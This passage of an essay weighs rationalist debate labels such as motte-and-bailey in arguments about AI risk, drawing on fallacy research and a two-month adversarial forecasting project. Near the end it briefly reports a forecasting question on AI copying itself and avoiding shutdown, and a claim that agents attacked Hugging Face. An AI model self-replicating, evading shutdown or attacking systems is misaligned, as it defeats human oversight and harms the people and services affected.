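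2. People who know the name recognize the pattern quickly, including in their own arguments.

Recognizing a fallacy quickly is less valuable when the fallacy is uncommon. Suppose that 10 out of 100 retreats from a bold claim to a modest one are motte-and-baileys, and the rest are honest concessions or clarifications. Suppose also that a reader who knows the label spots 9 of the 10 but wrongly suspects 27 of the other 90. Only 25% of the reader's 36 suspicions are then correct, which is enough to justify looking up what the person said before, but not accusing them. One of Boudry's readers similarly suggested treating fallacies as "risk signals to be examined, not automatic verdicts".

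The label is safer when people use it on themselves. In *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?*, Steven Novella (2017) says people should use their knowledge of fallacies mainly to find errors in their own thinking rather than in other people's. Someone about to write that AI might kill everyone can easily check whether they wrote last month that it will. But people may not want to check. They can also turn what they learn on others, as did the man who called Yudkowsky a sophisticated arguer, having learned the idea from Yudkowsky himself.

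3. A shared name saves people from explaining the same fault every time.

Another of Persuasion's readers asked how anyone can engage with the substance of an argument based on fallacies, and added that life is short. A label saves time among people who know it, but it replaces only the general explanation. A critic who writes "isolated demand for rigor" saves the one sentence it would take to explain that similar claims deserve similar standards. The critic still has to show that similar claims were held to a lower standard, which takes most of the effort.

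Shared words save no time if people understand them differently. In the first post in LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)*, a list of discussions about the site's vocabulary, Raemon complains that "slow" takeoff is a terrible term for something that may be even faster. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued over the same ambiguity. Another member of the community complained that people explain the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it may no longer behave well, mainly through metaphors and cryptic sayings. The same person thought the community still handled misleading names better than many academics, including those who study machine learning.

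### The case against labels

Critics argue that people should drop the labels and state their objections directly. They give five reasons, each of which would count against labels even if the others were false.

1. A label can replace the analysis it abbreviates.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described an extreme form of labels replacing argument in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), his study of "thought reform" in Communist China, which outsiders called brainwashing. He used the term "thought-terminating cliché" for short, definitive-sounding phrases that are easy to memorize and become "the start and finish of any ideological analysis". For example, people could use "bourgeois mentality" to dismiss a colleague's wish to explore other ideas or reach a balanced political judgment, without discussing the ideas or the judgment.

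Rationalist labels can be used in the same way, but the comparison has limits. Lifton says every group has some language of this kind and all systems of belief depend on it. The clichés he studied were also part of a system that controlled what people heard and demanded confessions from them, whereas someone who calls an argument a "motte-and-bailey" on a public forum can expect a reply.

Whether a label ends thought depends on what people do after using it. For example, some programmers complain that colleagues cite Chesterton's fence to block every change, while others say it makes them find out why the code is there. "Thought-terminating cliché" is itself a label that people can use to dismiss a fair accusation without examining it.

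2. A label moves the subject from the claim to the conduct of the person making it.

The philosopher Peter Suber coined the term "logical rudeness" for responses that let people avoid addressing a criticism. An older version of LessWrong's wiki entry *Logical rudeness* lists treating criticism as behavior to explain rather than answer as one major type. Saying "You're retreating to the motte" can do this, because it describes what the other person is doing without giving a reason to reject the bold claim. Randy Harris made a similar complaint about Shackel.

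Critics outside the community also use labels that have this effect. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and the philosopher Émile Torres uses it to argue that they form a dangerous ideology. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a defender replies that there is nothing sinister about atheists working together for a better world, and that if this makes a community a religion, "I'm all for religion". Some of Torres's criticisms concern particular arguments, such as Bostrom's view that tiny reductions in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain death of many people. Readers can assess that argument without deciding whether the movements resemble a religion, and settling either question would not establish how dangerous AI is.

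It is sometimes right to criticize how someone argues. If they keep switching between two claims, nobody can test either until they stop. But the critic then has to return to the claims. Suber himself warned that rudeness does not make a person wrong, and that it is rude to ignore an opponent's criticism because the opponent is rude.

3. The accused cannot answer without starting a second dispute about whether the label applies.

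Many fair criticisms start a second dispute. A writer accused of misquoting someone has to argue about whether the quotation is wrong, but anyone can settle that by checking the original. The second dispute is worth having if it is easier to settle than the first. In the argument over titotal's headline, the participants made progress once they had a rule about titles that they could check. A dispute about whether two predictions about AI are alike in every relevant respect may last as long as the original one.

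4. Outsiders cannot contest terms they do not know.

People who don't know the terms can look them up, since LessWrong defines most of them on public pages. But a definition may not tell them when the charge is fair, and by the time they have read it, the audience may have accepted the charge. The philosophers Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci complain in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015) that fallacy labels suggest the matter is already settled and needs no further thought. A link to a wiki page can give the same impression.

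Lifton quotes the linguist Edward Sapir's remark that "He talks like us" amounts to saying "He is one of us". An economist who criticizes AI forecasts without using rationalist vocabulary may therefore seem less competent than someone with a weaker argument who uses it. Briefly explaining each term when it first appears would let the economist answer the argument, though people who use the vocabulary would still have an advantage.

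5. A faulty argument may still have a true conclusion.

The argument from fallacy, also called the fallacy fallacy, is the mistake of inferring that a conclusion is false because someone gave a bad argument for it. Novella's example is a person who says the sky is blue because trees are green, which is a terrible argument for a true conclusion.

Someone who discovers that an argument for doom is worthless should return to their estimate from before they heard it, as they would after learning that an expert was paid for an endorsement. They should go lower only if they would have expected a true claim to attract better arguments by now. Boudry and colleagues defend similar reasoning about the claim that satanic cults were killing babies, because if they had been, somebody would probably have found bodies or noticed missing infants. The inference is weaker for AI, because few people would expect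 conclusive arguments about a technology that does not exist yet.

The premise is true, but it is only a reason not to infer too much from a label. A critic can say that an argument fails without claiming that its conclusion is false.

### The fallacy fork

Boudry and colleagues have a deeper objection, which they call the fallacy fork. If people define a fallacy strictly, it is clearly an error, but hardly anyone commits it. If they define it loosely enough to fit the arguments people really make, it covers reasoning that is often good.

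Their first example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, Latin for "after this, therefore because of this". Strictly defined, it means arguing that A caused B simply because B came after A. Even committed homeopaths don't reason like that. They may credit a pill for their recovery from a cold, but not for everything else that happened after they took it.

In practice, people argue that A probably caused B because B came soon after A and there is a plausible way for A to cause it. Someone who eats a wild mushroom and feels sick a few hours later has good reason to suspect the mushroom. The suspicion would be weaker if they were prone to airsickness and their plane had just taken off. A homeopath reasons in the same way but is wrong about the chemistry. A critic who just says "post hoc" leaves out the chemical objection, which is that such extreme dilutions can't have the claimed effect.

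Novella accepts that the fork exists but thinks most real fallacies fall in a "sweet spot" between the two definitions, where people qualify an argument enough to make it sound reasonable without making it so. He gives the example of people who conclude that a light in the sky is an alien spacecraft because they can't identify it. He compares Boudry to someone who denies that anyone is tall because tallness has no exact cutoff. Pigliucci, who co-wrote the paper, told Novella that he also disagreed with Boudry's final conclusions. Boudry later acknowledged that readers had mostly reacted with disbelief to his claim that clear-cut fallacies are rare.

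Novella is right that a category can have fuzzy edges and still contain clear cases. But to show that an argument belongs in his sweet spot, a critic has to discuss how strongly the speaker stated it and what background facts support it. Boudry and his co-authors want critics to discuss the same things, so their remaining disagreement with Novella is mostly about whether the label adds anything.

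Boudry makes an exception for the prosecutor's fallacy, a name for a well-defined error that people really make. The error is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Suppose a DNA profile matches one person in 100,000, the culprit lives in a city of a million, and the police have no other evidence. About ten innocent residents will match, along with the culprit. A resident who matches therefore has about a 91% chance of being innocent, not a 1 in 100,000 chance.

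### Whether the four labels escape

Each of the four labels has a strict reading and a looser one.

| Label | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Motte-and-bailey | Someone retreats from a bold claim when challenged and later repeats it without a new argument | Someone defends a modest claim and also believes a bolder one |
| Isolated demand for rigor | Someone applies a standard to one claim but not to another that is alike in every relevant respect | Someone wants more evidence for one claim than for another |
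| Fully general counterargument | Critics could raise the objection equally well whether the claim is true or false | The objection applies to many claims |
| Chesterton's fence | A reformer has no idea why an arrangement exists | A reformer may have missed one of its purposes |

Textbook fallacies are rare in their strict form because listeners would see through them at once. The motte-and-bailey is a partial exception, since a switch between claims can go unnoticed if months pass between the statements. The lack of fully documented cases in disputes about AI may therefore mean only that few people have documented them, or it may mean that there are few cases.

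A defender might add that this label avoids the fork because it concerns conduct rather than logic. Boudry and colleagues consider a similar defense from theorists who define fallacies as breaches of the rules of discussions in which both sides want to resolve a disagreement. They answer that many arguments have other purposes. Candidates in a televised presidential debate want votes, so it makes sense for them to hold their ground. Much of the public argument about AI also takes place in interviews and campaigns, where people are trying to win over an audience. But someone who switches claims on television still misleads viewers, so critics can fairly object even if nobody was trying to reach agreement.

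The label "isolated demand for rigor" does worse, because people usually dispute the comparison it relies on. Walton described the post hoc error as leaping too quickly to a conclusion without considering other factors, and Boudry and colleagues reply that this "leaves almost all the work to be done". Critics who allege an isolated demand for rigor likewise still have to show that the two claims are comparable, though they at least know to look for a comparable claim.

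The fully general counterargument comes closest to the prosecutor's fallacy because it can be defined as an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning the objection is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Few objections have a ratio of exactly 1, but the label is still useful for those that come close, since it is a mistake to treat such weak evidence as strong.

Chesterton's fence also works poorly as an accusation. Hardly anyone in AI policy is as ignorant as the first reformer in the story, and the weaker charge of having missed something could be made against every reformer. It works better as a question, because "Do you know why this rule exists?" is worth asking even when the answer is usually yes.

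One of Boudry's readers worried that his argument gives sophists "a ready-made shield", because they can answer any charge by saying everything depends on context. Critics can avoid this by supplying the context themselves.

### Rewriting an accusation

Boudry and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that bad reasoning is seldom stated clearly. Mill thought that making a sophist state his argument distinctly would often be enough to expose it. Accusers can apply the same test to their own charges. They should replace the label with the claims, who made them, the evidence, and any standard or comparison case the charge involves.

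Suppose a critic writes, "MIRI's case for doom is a motte-and-bailey." Without the label, the critic might write:

> The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that everyone dies, and MIRI says its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%. When reviewers objected to this confidence, Max Harms of MIRI replied that the book does not argue that readers should be more than 90% sure. What probability does MIRI want readers to accept, and where does it argue for that figure?

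The first claim is that extinction is nearly certain, and the second is that the book gives good reasons to expect extinction but doesn't justify near-certainty. The evidence is the title, the published figure and Harms's reply.

MIRI can answer the new version of the sentence in several ways, whereas it could do little with the original except deny it. Harms could say that he speaks only for himself. MIRI could explain that its leaders' figure depends on years of research that a short introductory book can't reproduce, and publish the main reasons. It could also point out that the figure assumes no aggressive policy response, or concede that the title should have included the word "probably".

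The rewrite also shows that the critic's evidence doesn't support a charge of motte-and-bailey. The figure and the reply come from different people, and the critic has quoted nobody who returned to the bold claim after giving it up. The evidence does support a smaller complaint, that MIRI publishes a very high probability and readers of its book can't find a justification for it. MIRI could fix this whether or not anyone there argued unfairly.

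Now suppose the critic makes the same charge against Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks doom is unlikely but worth preventing. The modest claim is easy to find. The bold claim would have to be that doom is likely, but he has published an essay arguing against that. Quoting Yudkowsky instead would attribute one person's view to another. The critic would then have shown only that Bentham's Bulldog worries about AI and that some other people worry more. He would agree, and it isn't a criticism of him, so in this case the label expresses only the critic's disapproval.

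A failed rewrite shows that the accuser doesn't yet have a case, but the accused may still have done something wrong. People often insinuate things they avoid saying outright, which leaves a critic with no claim to quote. Boudry and colleagues imagine a debate about a drug in which one speaker mentions that an opponent is on the manufacturer's payroll. The speaker could later deny having made any argument.

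They suggest asking what else would have to be true for the remark to matter. If someone responds to Amodei's warnings by saying that he sells AI, a listener could ask whether the speaker thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger to make his product look powerful, and what evidence the speaker has. The speaker might point to a warning that Amodei's company had evidence against, which would be worth discussing. If the speaker says they were only mentioning his job, the listener can go back to the warnings.

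## What research shows about fallacy accusations and bias training

There appears to be no study of how any of the four labels affects arguments about AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether critics get better answers when they write out their objection than when they write "motte-and-bailey". The nearest evidence is research on political arguments and textbook fallacies, and one project in which people who disagreed about AI risk spent two months discussing it.

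### Judging both sides of an argument

Yudkowsky's warning in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* relies on two experiments that Taber and Lodge reported in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They recruited 126 students for the first and 136 for the second, all from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. Each student spent less than an hour at a computer, considering affirmative action and gun control.

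Taber and Lodge asked the students to be evenhanded and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students, which should have encouraged fairness. On one issue, the students saw which organization, such as the National Rifle Association, each of 16 hidden arguments came from, and could open 8 of them. On the other, they rated four arguments for each side on a scale from 0 to 100.

The students still tended to open arguments from their own side and rate them as stronger. They looked for faults in opposing arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically. The uneven ratings were clearest among students with the strongest feelings and those who did best on a 17-question test of political knowledge.

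Rating opposing arguments lower can be reasonable, because someone with good evidence for a claim should expect to find more flaws in the arguments against it. Looking for flaws on only one side is harder to defend.

The experiments support Yudkowsky's warning only indirectly, because the test covered political facts, such as how many votes in Congress can override a veto, and not biases or fallacies. Taber and Lodge also measured what the students already knew rather than teaching them, so the knowledgeable students may have differed from the others in some other way. A list of fallacies would plausibly give people the same kind of ammunition, but these experiments didn't test that.

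Taber and Lodge also reported that students' attitudes became more extreme after they read arguments from both sides. This result is less secure. Taber and Lodge acknowledged that several earlier researchers had looked for this effect and not found it. *Confronting Core Issues*, a later paper, describes two studies modeled on theirs that used arguments tailored to the participants. Participants' attitudes did not become more extreme, even though the researchers encouraged them to defend their own side, and there was modest evidence that they became less certain. Yudkowsky's warning doesn't depend on the disputed result, because a person can scrutinize only the other side's arguments without becoming more extreme.

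Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that people can respond to good objections. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a chatbot offered believers evidence that addressed their particular beliefs. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. In the paper's own study, this also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Conspiracy theories are mostly about past events that left records, so there is more evidence to offer than about superintelligence. But the chatbot gave people specific evidence, which a label alone does not.

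### Agreeing on which fallacy it is

If careful readers can't agree on whether an argument contains a particular fallacy, an accuser should present the charge as a judgment and give reasons for it. Researchers have measured this kind of agreement while building collections of labeled examples for software that detects fallacies. They usually report a score that corrects for agreement by chance. One such score is Cohen's kappa,

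κ = (agreement observed − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two readers each labeled about half the texts fallacious, they would agree on about 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.515 would mean they agreed on about 76%.

Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, collected figures from earlier projects. The projects used different scores, so the comparison is rough.

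| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a comment is a personal attack | 0.79 |
| Checking Reddit discussions for one named fallacy at a time | 0.515 on average, from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy |
| Labeling fallacies in American political debates | 0.46 to 0.60 |
| Marking propaganda techniques in news articles | 0.26, or 0.60 after readers tried to resolve their differences |

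The Reddit figure comes from Saumya Sahai and colleagues (2021), who made the task fairly easy by asking about one fallacy at a time. People reading an argument online get no such prompt and may have dozens of fallacy names to choose from.

Helwe and colleagues discarded the existing fallacy labels on 200 texts and assigned new ones. They discussed each supposed fallacy, taking an average of 12 minutes per text and up to half an hour when they disagreed. The new labels at least partly matched the original ones for 71.5% of the texts. Much of the difference arose because they had changed the list of fallacies.

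Helwe and colleagues also decided that some passages have more than one correct label, and they accepted two or more for 65 passages. For example, someone says that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because they won the last one. A reader who thinks the two results are unrelated can call this a false cause. Another may think that the first win helps by making the candidate better known, and object only that the speaker has ignored everything else that matters.

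Four other people then looked for fallacies in 20 of the texts, and their answers were scored from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of a person's answers that were right with the share of the fallacies they found.

| What the readers had to identify | Average score | Random guessing, on all 200 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage is fallacious at all | 0.749 | 0.435 |
| Which of three broad kinds of fallacy it contains | 0.352 | 0.061 |
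| Which specific fallacy it contains | 0.186 | 0.010 |

The readers agreed even less with each other about specific fallacies. When Helwe and colleagues treated each reader's answers in turn as the correct ones, the other three never averaged a score above 0.144. Readers also lost points for marking different sentences, so these scores are not percentages of agreement. With only four readers and 20 texts, the exact numbers don't mean much. But the readers were far better at noticing that something was wrong than at naming it. An accuser who picks the wrong label may still have found a bad argument, which is a good reason to describe the fault in plain words.

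Researchers don't agree on the list of fallacies either. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) began with 41 fallacies from earlier work and reduced them to 20 after a trial on 15% of its data. It merged "post hoc" and "false cause" into "causal oversimplification", while *MAFALDA* treats false causes and oversimplified ones as separate fallacies. Merging similar categories makes it easier for readers to agree on a label, but the label is then less specific.

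None of these figures measures agreement about the four rationalist labels, and that agreement could be higher or lower. The readers mostly judged short texts. For the Reddit discussions, Helwe and colleagues gave them a comment, the one before it where available, and the thread's title. To confirm a motte-and-bailey, readers might need statements made months apart. They would be guessing without those statements, but might agree quite well if they had them, since it is easier to see whether someone repeated a claim than whether an appeal to emotion was excessive.

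People who disagree about AI will probably still disagree about some of the labels, even if they try to apply them fairly, because their background beliefs differ. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One reader may think this is a sensible warning, while another who believes the virus doesn't spread on surfaces may call it an appeal to fear. Similarly, a reader who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone will probably see a warning about extinction as useful information. Whether two predictions about AI deserve the same standard of proof also depends partly on how likely each one seems.

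### What follows an accusation

There is little direct evidence about whether people accused of a fallacy answer the criticism, become hostile or change their minds. Studies of personal attacks in online debates show how much forums can differ, but they don't show how people respond to fallacy accusations.

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point, called a delta, for an argument that convinces them. The rules forbid accusing someone of being unwilling to change their view, and moderators delete comments that break the rules. For *Before Name-calling* (2018), Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues obtained the whole forum, including the deleted comments, and found that 0.2% of posts were personal attacks.

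Personal attacks seem much more common on CreateDebate, another debating site. In *Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?*, Patel, Mukherjee and Mondal (2022) used a program to check 265,000 arguments from the site for personal attacks. It found them in 31.23% of the content, and a group of very active users posted significantly more of them than other users.

The difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Habernal and colleagues relied on moderators' decisions, while Patel and colleagues used software, which may count milder remarks. The forums also attract different people. Someone who asks strangers to change their mind has already agreed to be criticized, so the rule against questioning people's openness may not be what keeps Change My View polite.

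Calling an argument a motte-and-bailey is not necessarily a personal attack and wouldn't always break that rule. It comes close to a personal attack when the accuser adds that the other person is doing it on purpose. Saying that someone believes in doom because they want to feel important comes even closer.

The deltas would make Change My View a good place to study the labels. Researchers could compare threads in which someone used a label with similar threads in which someone made the same objection in plain words, then count the deltas and the hostile replies. The comparison could mislead, because people may be more likely to use labels once a discussion is already going badly. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning the two versions at random.

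Individual threads can't establish how often discussions recover from a fallacy accusation, because the threads people remember are unusual. Recovery is possible, since in the argument about titotal's headline, the accuser partly changed their mind after checking how other writers worded their titles.

### Teaching people to find faults

Boudry's students saw fallacies everywhere after he taught them the names, but he had no comparison group. To find out whether such lessons work, a researcher has to test people on sound arguments as well as faulty ones. For example, students might reject 60% of faulty arguments and 20% of sound ones before a course, then 90% of faulty arguments and 50% of sound ones afterwards. On a test with only faulty arguments, they would seem to have improved greatly. On a test with equal numbers of each, they would be right 70% of the time both before and after, because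 they would have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good arguments from bad.

One experiment tested for this kind of general suspicion, though it didn't teach anyone about fallacies. *Come Now, Let Us Reason Together* (Dacey, 2020) describes how Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then later showed each participant one of the participant's own arguments as if it were someone else's. Those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument more than half the time. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so hostility to a stranger doesn't fully explain the rejections.

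This result complicates the advice to use labels mainly on oneself, because people seem to be worse at finding faults in their own arguments than in the same arguments from someone else. A writer who worries about having changed "might" to "will" could therefore ask someone who disagrees to check. But the problems in the experiment had correct answers, and people will probably find it harder to judge an argument about AI that nobody can yet check.

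Discussion can help a lot with problems of that kind. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, but about 80% do in groups. According to Dacey, people in groups change their answers when they hear a good argument, rather than just following the most confident member. He concludes that critical thinking courses should also teach students how to find and organize good discussions.

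Dacey also discusses a warning from the philosopher Jeffrey Maynes that training people to avoid biases can make their judgment worse. For example, people who have heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger one. This shortcut often works because large cities get more attention. A student who learns to distrust it may replace it with a slower method that gives worse answers. Similarly, someone who learns that "appeal to authority" is a fallacy may stop trusting experts on subjects where they are usually right.

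Some training does seem to help. Dacey cites research showing that people become less overconfident when they practice "considering the opposite", which means looking for reasons they might be wrong. They don't need to know the name of a fallacy to do this.

### Two months of discussion about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has tested what happens when people argue about AI risk under much better conditions than a comment thread. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about the risk of extinction, and neither group persuaded the other much. To find out why they disagreed, FRI ran a smaller project on AI alone from April 1 to May 31, 2023. In July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested an explanation for the tournament's outcome, that many participants had never met the arguments before and had too many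 other questions to deal with. The smaller project's results also bear on that explanation.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

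The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarize each other's views. Moderators led most of the calls and occasionally stepped in on the forum when people became combative.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

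| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to about 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the skeptics had said. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which may have come from the discussion. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the estimates would have changed anyway.

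Simple misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, the two groups gave very similar lists of the best three arguments for each side. One concerned participant, for example, wrote that "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go wrong, and that "non-extinction looks conjunctive" because many things would have to go right. Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagree about much the same thing, and knowing both arguments didn't settle it for these participants either. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues admit that people who can summarize an argument may not fully understand it.

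The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the researchers proposed about 250, most of them about events before 2030, and participants made quick forecasts on 33. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a drop of roughly 5%.

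The figure is so small partly because surprising results are, by definition, unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a person who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of a result that would lower this estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, and the most likely outcome is a change of less than 5 percentage points.

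The two groups disagreed more about the more distant future. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

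The groups were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as a very large fall in population or well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so some of the original gap was about dates and what counts as doom. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found the focus on extinction confusing, because extremely bad outcomes seemed perhaps five times as likely. But a broader definition alone doesn't remove the disagreement, since the medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100.

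The groups also started from different assumptions. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted real examples of dangerous behavior.

It would be fair to call the skeptics' request an isolated demand for rigor only if the skeptics trusted similar theoretical arguments on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as a question for future research, asking whether the two groups would differ in the same way in other debates.

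The project was not designed to count bad arguments, so it can't show what share of the gap they caused. FRI also chose people who explained themselves well and were willing to cooperate, so labels for bad arguments could probably have done little to narrow the disagreement among these 22 people. Labels might do more in public disputes, where people misquote each other and change their claims more often. But even if everyone there argued well, a large disagreement would probably remain.

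Much of that disagreement is about premises. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts disagreements about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into differences over definitions, facts, causes and moral views. Accusing someone of motte-and-bailey can help with definitions, because it may make them say which kind of doom they mean, but it can't show whether training an AI to be helpful will also make it safe.

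Researchers who run experiments with their opponents seem to change their minds somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. They rarely gave up their original theories, but some learned when each side's theory held. These are their own accounts. They also usually had new results to discuss, whereas FRI's participants were arguing about an event that might happen decades later.

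FRI's forecasts are also more than three years old. The skeptics said that demonstrations of harmful, power-seeking behavior by AI were among the things most likely to change their estimates. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, although people can dispute whether they were seeking power. FRI could ask the same people for new estimates and check whether they changed as those people said in 2023 they would.
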